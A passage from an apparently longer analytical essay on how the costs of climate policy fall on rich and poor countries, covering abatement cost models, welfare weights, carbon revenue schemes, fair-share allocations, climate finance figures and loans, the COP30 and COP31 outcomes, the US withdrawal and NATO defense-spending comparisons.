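Integrated assessment models join a model of the economy to a model of the climate. The modeler chooses a temperature limit, finds a path of carbon prices that meets it, and compares each region's output with and without the policy. Some models represent power plants and fuels in detail. Others use a simple cost curve for each region, often one fitted to the detailed models. *Persistent inequality in economically optimal climate policies* (Gazzotti, Emmerling and colleagues, 2021) uses fitted curves of this kind in a model of more than 50 regions.

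The cost curve can decide much of the answer. Young-Brun, Dennig and colleagues (2025), in *Within-country inequality and the shaping of a just global climate policy*, model 179 countries and assume that removing the last ton of emissions costs the same everywhere. They call this cost the backstop price. Their assumptions imply that

cost as a share of GDP = (carbon intensity × backstop price / 2.6) × μ^2.6

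where carbon intensity is emissions per dollar of GDP and μ is the fraction of emissions that the country cuts. The same carbon tax leads to the same μ in every country. The table shows two economies with a tax of $100 a ton, assuming a backstop price of $500.

| | Emits 0.3 kg per dollar of GDP | Emits 0.9 kg per dollar of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions cut | 37% | 37% |
| Average cost per ton cut | $38 | $38 |
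| Abatement cost, share of GDP | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Carbon tax paid, share of GDP | 1.9% | 5.7% |

The second economy loses a larger share of its GDP at the same cost per ton, like China in the earlier comparison with the United States. The experimenters in Beijing treated high emissions per dollar as a sign that cuts are cheap, but in this model, higher emissions per dollar mean that a given percentage cut costs a country more of its income.

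Tax payments are separate from the cost of mitigation because the government can return the money. Chichilnisky reported estimates that a global tax of $25 per ton of carbon would come to 4.4% of national income in China, 1.25% in Mexico, 0.75% in the United States and 0.33% in France. These figures are more than 30 years old, and they overstate each country's losses because they measure tax payments. But they show the same pattern, with the tax taking a larger share of income in the two poorer countries.

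The IPCC, the UN's panel on climate science, compares how much GDP each region would lose in 2050 under a uniform carbon price, assuming no transfers between countries and no climate damage. In such comparisons, the losses are usually largest in economies that burn a lot of fossil fuel for each dollar they earn or depend on exporting it, such as those in the Middle East and the former Soviet Union. North America and Western Europe usually lose a smaller share of GDP. A low income alone doesn't make the loss large, and a very poor country that burns little coal or oil may lose a smaller share than a rich one.

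### When a dollar matters more to the poor

In the example with two countries, the cheapest plan takes 2% of consumption from people who live on $5,000 a year to spare people who live on $50,000. Chichilnisky and Heal (1994), in *Who Should Abate Carbon Emissions*, showed that equal marginal costs are the right target only if money can move freely between countries or if the planner ignores who has it. Without transfers, the planner should equalize

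welfare weight × marginal utility of consumption × marginal abatement cost

across countries. The welfare weight is how much a country's well-being counts in the world total, and marginal utility is the well-being its people get from one more dollar. With logarithmic utility, marginal utility is one divided by consumption. If the weights are equal and the rich country consumes ten times as much per person, it should therefore keep cutting until its marginal cost is ten times the poor country's.

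In the example, the rich country would then cut 250 million tons at a marginal cost of $250 a ton, and the poor country would cut 50 million at $25 a ton. The total cost would more than double, to about $32 billion, but the poor country would pay only $0.6 billion of it.

Chichilnisky and Heal present their rule as a condition for efficiency, which is easy to misread. If the total cut is fixed and countries can't pay each other, any change in the division that helps one country hurts another, so every division is efficient in the economist's sense, including the one with equal marginal costs. The welfare weights determine which division the rule selects.

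In Chichilnisky and Heal's model, well-being is consumption to the power α times atmospheric quality to the power 1 − α. Their second result, stated as a general one, is that the share of income a country spends on abatement should rise with its income, but their equations support this only if α is below one half. If α is 0.9, the planner's best plan has a country ten times as rich as another spend only about 1.6 times as much money, so the poorer country gives up a share of its income about six times as large. Marginal utility falls only slowly as consumption rises in this case, so the planner has little reason to spare the poor.

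Anthoff (2011), in *Optimal Global Dynamic Carbon Abatement*, extended the rule to emissions that build up over time. The best marginal cost for each region is proportional to its consumption per person raised to the power η, which measures aversion to inequality. If one region consumes ten times as much per person as another, its marginal cost should be 10 times as high when η is 1 (logarithmic utility), about 32 times when η is 1.5, and 100 times when η is 2. Anthoff also found that ruling out transfers lowered the best total emissions cut under standard assumptions but raised it when the planner was more averse to inequality.

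Budolfson and Dennig, in *Optimal global climate policy and regional carbon prices*, estimated such prices with a regional model that also includes inequality within each region. Even with η at 1, the best prices for the richest regions were higher than the Stern Review's low discount rate would imply, and those for the poorest were lower than studies with very high discount rates recommend. In a middle case, total emissions were about the same as under the best uniform price, but the gain in welfare was worth more than a permanent 1% rise in consumption.

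### Trading and transfers

Differentiated prices waste money. In the example, the rich country pays $250 to cut its last ton while the poor country could cut another for $25. If the countries keep their obligations of 250 and 50 million tons but can trade, the price settles at $100, the poor country cuts an extra 150 million tons, and the rich country pays it $15 billion for them.

| Plan | Rich country cuts | Poor country cuts | Rich country's net cost | Poor country's net cost |
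|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal marginal costs, no payments | 100 million tons | 200 million tons | $5 billion (0.1%) | $10 billion (2%) |
| Chichilnisky and Heal's rule, no payments | 250 million tons | 50 million tons | $31 billion (0.6%) | $0.6 billion (0.1%) |
| The same obligations, with trading | 100 million tons | 200 million tons | $20 billion (0.4%) | a gain of $5 billion (1%) |

Trade makes both countries better off than the second plan does, and it moves emissions cuts back to where they are cheapest. Chichilnisky and Hammond (2016), in *The Kyoto Protocol and Beyond*, proved this for any starting division of a fixed total of permits. If each country receives enough permits to cover what it would have emitted anyway, none loses from trading, and all can gain unless the division was already the cheapest. They point out that the 1994 result, which Chichilnisky also worked on, depends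 on each country consuming only its own output, which rules out buying and selling permits. The 2016 paper relaxes that assumption.

This reply separates where the cuts happen from who pays for them, but it still requires a judgment about fairness. The initial allocation of permits determines who pays, so governments that can't agree on how to divide the cuts would have to agree on how to divide the permits. Anthoff doubts that rich countries would accept an allocation designed to move large sums to poor ones, but he thinks differentiated prices may be just as hard to agree on.

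In a chapter of *Environmental Markets*, edited by Chichilnisky and Heal (2000), Jean-Charles Hourcade and Laurent Gilotte expect governments to exaggerate their costs under either system. They suggest the same tax everywhere for industry, to avoid distorting international competition, and different taxes for households and transport. They also note that some differences in cost have little to do with income or technology. For example, Los Angeles can't adopt the layout of a compact city with trams.

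Another reply, which Chichilnisky and Heal attribute to Martins and Sturm, is that marginal costs should be equal unless a worse climate harms people directly as well as reducing production. Chichilnisky and Heal accept that this is the critical issue. Anthoff's model casts doubt on that, because it counts climate damage only as lost consumption, yet marginal costs still differ between rich and poor regions when there are no transfers. The ban on transfers seems to matter more than the kind of damage.

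### Contested welfare weights

In the example, a planner who used equal weights and could move money freely would transfer $2.25 trillion a year from the rich country to the poor one, so that both consumed the same amount. That is 150 times the cost of the emissions cuts, and few governments accept such a transfer. Someone who rejects it can reasonably ask why the same weights should decide who cuts emissions.

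Many modelers avoid the question by using Negishi weights, which are larger for richer regions. These exactly offset the lower marginal utility of the rich, so a dollar counts the same everywhere and the best plan has a uniform carbon price without transfers. But this builds the existing distribution of wealth into the answer. If people in the rich country consume ten times as much as people in the poor one and utility is logarithmic, the well-being of each person in the rich country counts ten times as much. Young-Brun and colleagues reject these weights because they make it irrelevant whether rich or poor regions bear the costs and damages.

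The choice of welfare weights also affects how high a uniform carbon price should be. According to *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (2025), counting everyone's well-being equally gives a higher uniform price than Negishi weights do if and only if poorer nations prefer a higher price than richer ones.

### What carbon revenue could pay for

Young-Brun and colleagues used their model to compare six ways of limiting warming to 2°C by taxing carbon and returning the revenue. The model divides each country's people into ten income groups, each with its own costs and damages. Without these policies, warming reaches 2.9°C by 2100.

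They measure welfare as the amount of consumption that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual unequal distribution, with η set at 1.5. If half the people consume $4,000 and half consume $40,000, average consumption is $22,000, but welfare by this measure is only about $9,200. Moving money to the poor therefore raises welfare greatly, even if it does nothing for the climate.

A uniform carbon tax raises up to $4 trillion a year. If everyone in the world receives an equal payment from it, welfare rises by up to 15% compared with no climate policy. But these payments require moving up to 2.25% of global GDP between countries, and the poorer half of people in high-income countries are slightly worse off in 2030.

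The second scheme uses the revenue to compensate low-income countries for all the climate damage they suffer, and each country shares out the rest equally among its own people. Full compensation takes about $100 billion (5% of the revenue) in 2030 and $500 billion (15%) in 2050. Welfare rises by up to 5%. Later in the century, compensation uses up all the revenue, because damage grows while emissions and the tax receipts from them disappear. If lower-middle-income countries also receive compensation, the revenue falls short within a few decades.

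| Change in consumption per person in 2030 | Equal payment to everyone in the world | Compensation for low-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer half of people in low-income countries | +$430 (68%) | +$190 (20%) |
| Poorer half of people in high-income countries | small loss | gain |

The richest tenth of people in high-income countries lose about $1,800 each, which is less than 2% of their consumption.

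The compensation scheme is less generous to poorer countries than it looks, because low-income countries are a small group. Every country pays the same fraction of its carbon revenue into the fund, so its payment depends on its emissions, not its income. China and India are among the largest contributors in 2030, along with the United States.

The difference between uniform and differentiated taxes is smaller when no money crosses borders. If each person gets back exactly the tax they paid, differentiated taxes do better, as Chichilnisky and Heal's rule suggests. If each government instead shares its revenue equally among its people, the uniform tax does better until about 2050. Under differentiated taxes, poor countries' rates stay low for decades, so they collect less revenue to give to their poorest households.

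Within a country, a carbon tax can fall harder on richer households than on poorer ones. In the formula that Young-Brun and colleagues use, richer households pay a larger share of their consumption where GDP per person is below roughly $24,000, and a smaller share where it is higher. Poor households in poor countries buy little fuel, but they can gain from the payments only if the money reaches them. The model assumes that distributing it costs almost nothing, which Young-Brun and colleagues accept may be unrealistic in the least developed countries.

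### Fair-share allocations

Other researchers start from a principle of fairness, such as equal emissions per person, and divide the remaining emissions accordingly. These shares are entitlements, not estimates of cost. A country that emits more than its share would have to pay for cuts elsewhere.

The starting point for dividing emission rights matters. Suppose people in one country emit 16 tons each a year, people in an equally large country emit 4, and the world has 20 years to bring emissions steadily to zero. If everyone has equal rights from the first day, each person may emit 100 tons in total. If each country's allowance instead starts at its current emissions and falls in a straight line to zero, people in the first country may emit 160 tons each and people in the second 40.

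*Effect of discontinuous fair-share emissions allocations immediately based on equity* (Robiou du Pont, Dekker and colleagues, 2025) shows that allowances based on a country's current emissions reward past inaction, and that the reward grows each time researchers update the starting point. The paper instead applies fairness principles immediately, so a country's allowance can fall far below what it emits today. Countries that emit more than their allowance can't close that gap at home right away, so they would have to finance cuts abroad at once. By this measure, the targets of the G7 countries, Russia and China account for most of the gap between the world's 2030 targets and what is needed, while some countries' targets match their allocations for 1.5°C. In the Utrecht University article *Countries' carbon budget math is broken* (2025), Robiou du Pont also describes a growing role for courts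 in enforcing climate justice.

These allocations vary widely with the principle behind them. Dekker, Daioglou and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the black box of fair national emissions targets*, estimate that they imply between $0.5 trillion and $7.4 trillion of international finance in 2030. The upper figure is more than three times the total carbon revenue for that year in the model by Young-Brun and colleagues. The IPCC's draft report stated that equitable burden sharing leads to negative allowances for developed countries and China by mid-century, but its *List of corrigenda to be implemented* limited this claim to "some interpretations" of equitable burden sharing. Most common principles require more from rich countries than a uniform carbon price does, but how much more is unclear.

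### Discounting, capital costs and damage

Mitigation costs money now and prevents damage later, so its value depends on how heavily a country discounts future losses. With logarithmic utility, a country whose consumption per person grows by 5% a year should value a dollar of damage in 30 years at about 23 cents today, because its people will be much richer by then. At 1% growth, the figure is 74 cents. A poor country that expects to grow quickly may therefore want a lower carbon price now than a slow-growing rich country, even if it is more vulnerable to climate damage.

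The calculation changes when a rich country considers damage in a poor one. Suppose people in the rich country consume $50,000 today, and the victims will consume $10,000 in 50 years. An extra dollar adds five times as much to the victims' well-being, so even if the rich country discounts future well-being by 1% a year, a dollar of damage to them is worth about $3 today. Anthoff notes that the discount rate can be negative in such cases. How much a rich country should spend therefore depends heavily on whether its government counts foreign losses in this way.

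Borrowing costs affect poor countries more directly. Most of the cost of a wind or solar plant comes at the start, and lenders usually charge more in poorer countries. Repaying $1,000 over 25 years costs about $64 a year at 4% interest and $128 at 12%, so the same solar panels can cost twice as much a year in the poorer country. High interest adds less to the cost of a gas plant because much of that cost is fuel. Young-Brun and colleagues leave out this difference by assuming one backstop price for the whole world. Their model probably understates what deep cuts would cost poor countries that have to borrow at high rates. Cheaper loans could reduce that burden without changing which countries make the cuts.

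Leaving out climate damage has the opposite effect. Cost comparisons like the IPCC's count what a poor country spends on mitigation but not the floods and failed harvests that global emissions cuts prevent. Hartvig (2025) compared two economic models of reaching net-zero emissions by 2050 and found far more uncertainty about climate damage than about mitigation costs. The burden on poor people also depends on how the damage is distributed. Budolfson and Dennig describe two equally large groups that consume $4,000 and $40,000 per person and jointly lose 5% of their consumption. If losses are proportional to consumption, each poor person loses $200. If everyone loses the same amount, each poor person loses $1,100, more than a quarter of their consumption.

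## What countries have pledged and paid

Governments have to negotiate how much each country cuts its emissions, whereas in an economic model a planner can decide this. Since 1992 governments have moved from binding targets for rich countries alone to pledges that each country writes for itself.

### From one list of countries to self-set pledges

In the 1992 UN climate convention, governments accepted "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". Under this principle, every country has a duty to protect the climate, but the duty is heavier for countries that did more to cause the problem or can afford to do more. Developed countries, which are listed in an annex, agreed to take the lead. Every nation eventually signed, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*, and the United States was the first industrialized nation to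 ratify.

A country's responsibility for past emissions may not match its ability to pay. Ukraine emitted a great deal in Soviet times and is now fairly poor, while Singapore is rich but has a small share of past emissions.

In the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, industrialized countries accepted binding targets that averaged about 5% below 1990 emissions for the years 2008 to 2012. Developing countries had no targets. The US Senate had voted 95 to 0 that summer against any treaty that bound the United States without also committing developing countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol. Canada withdrew in 2011. The targets also did not reliably reflect effort, because Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level and its emissions had already fallen sharply when the Soviet economy collapsed.

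The 2015 Paris Agreement has no such division. Each party designs its own emissions plan and should strengthen it every five years, as Just Security explains. A government must submit a plan but has no legal duty to achieve it. Article 2 commits the parties to implement the agreement in a way that reflects the 1992 principle, "in the light of different national circumstances", so King's College London's *COP30* goes a little too far when it describes the principle as downgraded to the preamble. The added words about national circumstances let a country's duties change as it grows richer.

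Almost every country takes part in the new system. UNFCCC's draft *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026) reports that 163 parties had submitted new pledges by November 9, 2026. It puts warming at around 2.6°C if governments carry out their plans in full, compared with more than 4°C in some projections from before the agreement. Climate Solutions News' *Global Climate Finance Hits $1.9tn a Year* (2026) reports that the pledges would cut emissions by only about 6% by 2035. A cut this small is roughly what the voluntary-provision model would predict, since each government chooses its own contribution and most of the benefit goes to other countries.

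### Ranking the largest emitters

Comparisons of national effort depend heavily on the measure used. The table uses rounded 2023 figures for greenhouse gas emissions, excluding land use, and GDP at market exchange rates. It assumes that each economy cuts a tenth of its emissions at an average cost of $50 a ton.

| | Total emissions (billion tons) | Tons per person | GDP per person | Cost per person | Cost as a share of GDP |
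|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 16 | 11 | $12,500 | $55 | 0.44% |
| United States | 6 | 18 | $82,000 | $90 | 0.11% |
| India | 4 | 3 | $2,500 | $15 | 0.60% |
| European Union | 3 | 7 | $41,000 | $35 | 0.09% |

Among China, the United States and India, China has the highest total emissions, the United States has the highest emissions per person, and India faces the highest cost as a share of income. The average Indian emits a sixth as much as the average American, yet the same percentage cut would take more than five times as large a share of India's income as of America's.

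The last column depends on the method of converting currencies. Adjusting for local prices raises GDP per person to about $10,000 in India, where goods and services are cheaper, and $25,000 in China. The cost is then 0.15% of income in India and 0.22% in China, which moves China to the top and puts India fairly close to the United States. Market exchange rates are better suited to imported turbines, while the adjusted figures are better suited to local construction work.

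Governments have pledged different percentage cuts in emissions. The European Union has promised to cut emissions to between 66% and 72.5% below 1990 levels by 2035. The Biden administration promised a cut of 61% to 66% from 2005 levels by the same year, but the Trump administration has abandoned that pledge. China promised in 2025 to cut emissions by 7% to 10% from their peak by 2035, its first pledge of an absolute cut. India has pledged to emit 45% less per dollar of GDP in 2030 than in 2005, so its total emissions can keep rising as its economy grows.

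Richer countries have mostly promised larger cuts, in line with both the 1992 principle and the exploitation hypothesis. If the European Union and China kept their promises, the average European would emit roughly 3 tons in 2035 and the average Chinese person a little over 10. By that measure, China, which is much poorer, has made a less demanding pledge than the European Union. Many of the poorest countries emit less than a ton per person, and their pledges often depend on receiving finance.

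The cuts countries have made follow a similar order. By 2023 the European Union's emissions were about 37% below their 1990 level, and those of the United States were about a sixth below their 2005 level. China's emissions were about four times their 1990 level, and India's were nearly three times. But part of the fall in Europe came from the collapse of heavy industry in former communist countries, and much of the American fall came from cheap shale gas. Some factories also moved to Asia, and their emissions moved with them. The cuts from industrial collapse and cheap gas help the climate as much as any others, but the size of a country's cut is a poor measure of what it gave up.

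Rich countries can promise the largest cuts and still promise too little by the standard of the fair-share studies in the previous section. But Robiou du Pont and colleagues group China with the G7 countries and Russia, so the shortfall doesn't strictly separate rich countries from poor ones.

### How each side states its case

Rich countries argue that the 1992 division is out of date. Western governments want countries that have become wealthy since then, such as China and Saudi Arabia, to contribute to climate finance, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Rich nations topped US$100bil climate finance goal again in 2023, 2024* (2026). They also say that their own budgets are under strain and that private investors should do more.

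Critics have a point about which countries are listed as developed. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, keeps the official count of climate finance. Its *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013-2024* counts Bulgaria and Romania as developed countries and Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates as developing ones, although Singapore's GDP per person is about five times Bulgaria's.

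Developing countries argue that rich countries caused climate change and accepted a legal duty to pay for it. Volcovici (2026) notes in *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* that the United States is the second-largest emitter today but the largest historically. Developing countries want grants because loans add to their debts. They also object to measures such as the European Union's carbon border charge, which makes importers pay for the emissions from producing certain goods. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), writing for a campaign network sympathetic to these countries, report in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* that one delegate accused European governments of hypocrisy for opposing fossil fuels while buying African gas.

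Some developing countries already contribute to climate finance as shareholders in multilateral development banks, such as the World Bank, which borrow on financial markets and lend to governments. The OECD attributes $20.8 billion of these banks' $71.3 billion of climate finance in 2024 to developing countries. The dispute is therefore partly about whether China and the Gulf states should have a formal duty to do what some of them already do voluntarily. A formal duty would matter because other countries could hold them to it.

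### The $100 billion goal

In 2009, developed countries promised to provide and mobilize $100 billion a year for climate action in developing countries by 2020, and later extended the goal to 2025. The table shows the official total for each year, as listed in *Climate Finance Short-Changed, 2026 Update* (Kowalzig, Cherry-Virdee and colleagues, 2026), and its value in 2009 dollars, adjusted using US consumer prices.

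| Year | Official total | At 2009 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $83.3 billion | $69 billion |
| 2021 | $89.6 billion | $71 billion |
| 2022 | $115.9 billion | $85 billion |
| 2023 | $132.8 billion | $94 billion |
| 2024 | $136.7 billion | $94 billion |

Developed countries missed the $100 billion goal for two years and have met it since, as they had not promised to adjust it for inflation. But in 2024 the total still bought slightly less than $100 billion would have when they made the promise, and it had stopped growing in real terms.

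The total combines public money from governments, their share of lending by the development banks, export credits, and private investment that public money helped to attract. Private investment rose by $7.6 billion in 2024, according to OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026). The total rose by only $3.9 billion, so the rest must have fallen. Public finance fell from $104.3 billion in 2023 to $101.6 billion in 2024, calculated by subtracting the private investment and export credits that Argus Media reports from the total. Private investment can be very useful to the recipient, but investors who expect a profit are not bearing a burden, so the growth in 2024 doesn't mean that rich countries sacrificed more.

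The official total for 2024 is about 0.22% of developed countries' combined GDP of about $62 trillion. It leaves out what developing countries spend on climate action from their own budgets, because the OECD counts only money attributable to developed countries. Climate Solutions News reports a UN figure of $1.9 trillion a year for 2023 and 2024, which covers climate finance worldwide. Neither number shows how rich and poor countries divide the total cost.

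At the 2024 UN climate conference in Baku, governments set a new goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries "taking the lead". As Kowalzig and colleagues point out, the decision doesn't set the share that developed countries must provide. It also counts all climate finance from the development banks, including the part supported by developing countries' own shares in those banks. Counting the 2024 figures this way would raise the total from $136.7 billion to $157.5 billion with no new money. Reaching $300 billion by 2035 would then take growth of 6% a year, compared with 7.4% under the old rules.

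### What a loan costs the lender and the borrower

According to Argus Media, loans made up 73% of public climate finance in 2023 and 67% in 2024, while grants made up 24% and 29%. The official total counts a loan at its face value, so a $100 million loan counts the same as a $100 million grant. Economists compare the two by working out a loan's grant equivalent, which is the amount lent minus the present value of the repayments (what they are worth today).

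Suppose the borrower repays $100 million in 20 equal yearly payments, and the lender could earn 5% on another loan with the same risk.

| Terms | Yearly repayment | Present value of repayments | Grant equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | 0 | 0 | $100 million |
| Loan at 2% | $6.1 million | $76 million | $24 million |
| Loan at 5% | $8.0 million | $100 million | 0 |
| Loan at 6% | $8.7 million | $109 million | −$9 million |

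With the cheap loan, the lender pays for about a quarter of the project and the borrower pays for the rest. At 5%, the lender gives up nothing, and at 6% it makes a profit. Each of the four lines would add $100 million to the official total.

The borrower may still gain more than the lender loses. If a poor country would otherwise have to borrow at 12%, it would value the repayments on the 2% loan at only $46 million and gain $54 million. This is the best argument for loans, because $24 million of public money then gives the borrower a $54 million benefit. The argument is stronger for a solar plant that earns enough to repay the debt than for a sea wall, whose loan the government has to repay from taxes. But when the project cuts emissions, the borrower pays most of the cost of a benefit that goes largely to the rest of the world.

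Kowalzig and colleagues, who work with the charity Oxfam, estimated developed countries' real climate finance effort at $31 billion to $42.5 billion in 2023 and $32.5 billion to $44.5 billion in 2024. They counted the grant equivalent of the finance and only part of the money for projects in which climate is a secondary aim. Even the upper figure for 2024 is about a third of the official total, or 0.07% of developed countries' GDP.

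Oxfam campaigns for more grants, and the lower end of its range uses the strictest assumptions that any donor applies to its own projects. But the size of the estimate is plausible. Grants alone come to about $29 billion, 29% of the public total for 2024, so the estimate implies that loans add only a modest amount after repayments. Kowalzig and colleagues report that the OECD's method for calculating grant equivalents now gives fairly similar results, because market interest rates have risen towards the fixed rates it uses.

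Loan terms also depend on who lends. About three-quarters of the loans that governments made directly in 2023 and 2024 had easier terms than the market offers, according to Argus Media. Only about a quarter of loans from multilateral institutions did, according to Eurodad's *OECD climate finance report confirms increasing reliance on private sector and loans*, and these institutions provided 90% of their climate finance as loans. Kowalzig and colleagues estimate that donors' effort in 2024 was at most 64% of the reported sum for direct finance but only 22% for the development banks. Since the $300 billion goal counts all the banks' lending, governments could come much closer to it with little extra effort.

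CARE reports in *Two-thirds of climate funding for Global South is loans* (2025) that developing countries pay back $7 for every $5 they receive. This comparison makes loans look worse than they are. For example, a borrower might repay $122 million on a $100 million loan at 2%, but much of it is due many years later, when a dollar is worth less to both sides.

Low-income countries received $9.6 billion in 2024, down from a peak of $11.1 billion in 2022, according to the OECD. That is 7% of the total and roughly $13 per person. Down To Earth's *Developed economies deliver $136.7 billion in climate finance in 2024* reports that lower-middle-income countries received 39%. Nearly two-thirds of climate finance went to mitigation, which tends to be funded where there are emissions to cut. About a quarter went to adaptation, which means preparing for the effects of climate change. Adaptation is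 often the more urgent need for a poor country with low emissions, but it brings donors fewer benefits, so a self-interested donor would give less to it.

### Belém, Antalya and the American withdrawal

At COP30, the annual UN climate conference, held in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, governments agreed to triple adaptation finance by 2035, rather than by 2030 as some had proposed. The final text also dropped 2025 as the baseline year, according to Carbon Brief's *Why COP30's tripling adaptation finance target is less ambitious than it seems*, so it is unclear exactly what they promised to triple. Pledges to the Adaptation Fund, a small UN fund for poorer countries, came to about $135 million against a target of $300 million, according to IIED's *Putting pledges into practice*.

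COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, ended on November 22, 2026, without agreement on its main political text, the "Antalya pact". Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable nations rejected the text, which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or scaling up climate finance. Governments also did not decide on a proposed $120 billion target for adaptation.

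Chatterjee and Kung blame the EU, which they say threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned moving away from fossil fuels. In their account, many developing countries were willing to accept the pact despite its weakness on finance. From both accounts, the split does not seem to have been simply between rich and poor countries. Some small island states wanted stronger language on fossil fuels, while other developing countries feared it would hurt their economies.

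The negotiations on finance went badly too. One draft had 123 sets of brackets, which mark wording that negotiators haven't agreed on. According to Carbon Brief's *Slimmed-down climate finance text lands, with most substance gone* (2026), the next draft was cut from 11 pages to two and had a single set of brackets around the whole text. The conference eventually adopted a decision on finance, which Chatterjee and Kung consider weak. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* reports agreements on 36 agenda items, including a new board for the Adaptation Fund on which developing countries keep a majority.

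The United States sent no official delegation to either conference. Its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect on January 27, 2026 (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2025). It has also given notice that it is leaving the 1992 convention, which no other country has done. That withdrawal takes effect on February 27, 2027 (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2026). Only parties to the convention can join the Paris Agreement, so a later president who wanted to return would have to rejoin both. Democratic lawmakers promised in Antalya that the country would come back.

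Gelles and Friedman (2026) report in *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* that the United States is no longer trying to cut its emissions and has stopped funding vulnerable countries. In the voluntary-provision model, the other givers would respond by giving more. In the earlier example with endowments of 1, 2 and 3, if the richest player stopped giving, the middle player would raise their gift from 1/3 to 1, but the total would still fall from 1.67 to 1.

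Early evidence suggests that other rich countries have not stepped in as the United States has cut its aid. Development aid, the source of much climate finance, fell by 23.3% in 2025, the largest drop on record. NRDC's *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026* (2026) attributes the fall to cuts by many donors. New pledges of public climate finance fell by more than 70% in 2026, according to *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* (Gabbatiss, 2026). Neither figure is conclusive, because the United States accounts for some of the decline in aid, and pledges can vary a lot from year to year because donors often make them for several years at once. Still, if other rich countries had stepped in, so many of them would probably not be cutting aid. They may be responding as players in laboratory experiments often do when a partner stops giving, or they may need the money for defense.

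### NATO as an older test

Economists have tested Olson's hypothesis on military alliances for much longer. If one ally's forces deter an attack on all of them, defense is a public good. In a 1966 study, Olson and Zeckhauser ranked NATO members by their 1964 GDP and by the share of it that they spent on defense. The two rankings had a statistically significant positive correlation.

The relationship weakened after the 1960s. A common explanation is that NATO adopted a strategy in 1967 that relied more on conventional forces. American nuclear weapons protected every ally at once, which made them close to a pure public good. A tank division protects the border where it is stationed much better than other borders, so each country gained more from its own spending and had less reason to rely on the United States.

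The table gives NATO's figures for defense spending as a share of GDP in the alliance's four largest economies and four smaller ones close to Russia.

| | 2014 | 2025 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| Germany | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| United Kingdom | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| France | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| Poland | 1.9% | 4.5% |
| Estonia | 1.9% | 3.4% |
| Latvia | 0.9% | 3.7% |
| Lithuania | 0.9% | 4.0% |

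In 2014 the United States spent by far the largest share of its GDP on defense, and two of the smallest allies spent the least. By 2025, all four of the smaller and poorer countries spent a larger share than the United States. These four are a selected group, however, and other small allies, such as Belgium and Luxembourg, spent only about 2%. The United States still accounts for around 60% of the alliance's defense spending and a little over half of the alliance's GDP, although many US forces are in Asia or elsewhere. The rich side therefore pays far more in absolute terms, while some of the poorer allies spend a larger share of their income.

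These figures are better evidence about how stakes affect spending than the older example of Greece and Turkey. Russia's attacks on Ukraine in 2014 and 2022 greatly increased the danger to Russia's neighbors without making them richer, and their spending rose much more than that of France or the United Kingdom. A country's stake can also be measured by its distance from Russia, separately from its spending, so explaining spending by stakes isn't circular.

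American pressure also mattered. President Trump repeatedly suggested the United States might not defend allies that spent too little, and in June 2025 the allies promised to spend 5% of GDP on defense and related needs by 2035. This threat is possible because a military guarantee is partly excludable, meaning the provider can withhold it from a particular country. Nobody can withhold a stable climate from a country that refuses to pay. This may be one reason NATO has a common percentage target and the Paris Agreement doesn't.

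### Why contributions don't reveal their causes

The amount a country gives doesn't show whether it gives because it is rich, has a lot at stake, can act cheaply or gave in to pressure. With the earlier formula for a giver's contribution share, 1 − G/(αpe), someone who observes the share, the endowment e and the total amount of the good G can work out only the product of α and p, not either one separately.

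Suppose that G is 8 and that two countries each have an endowment of 10.

| | Values the good (α) | Productivity (p) | Spends | Supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 2 | 0.5 | 2 (20%) | 1 |
| Country B | 0.5 | 2 | 2 (20%) | 4 |

Two countries could each spend a fifth of their wealth on a shared good even if Country A cares four times as much about it and Country B can produce it at a quarter of the cost. Measuring how much each supplies would distinguish them, but this is difficult for emissions cuts, because one has to know what a country would have emitted without its climate policy. Solar subsidies, for example, may also be meant to clean the air or win export markets.

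Bargaining power is another unknown. A third country might spend 2 only because a powerful neighbor threatened it with tariffs, and its accounts would look the same. In the threshold game with endowments of 36 and 12, self-interested players could contribute 18 and 6 or 12 and 12, so the division alone doesn't show whether they followed a fairness rule or one of them bargained harder. Climate conferences decide by consensus, which gives even a small country some power to block a decision, and this power has little to do with its wealth or costs.

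Events that change one factor and leave the others unchanged are more informative. Russia's invasion of Ukraine changed its neighbors' stakes, and shale gas lowered the cost of cutting emissions in the United States. The American withdrawal from climate policy is harder to explain in these terms. Between 2024 and 2026 the government changed, but the country did not become poorer or less exposed to climate change, and clean energy did not become much more expensive. In the model, a country is one player with fixed preferences, so an economist who had inferred the American stake from its contributions in 2024 would have been badly wrong two years later.
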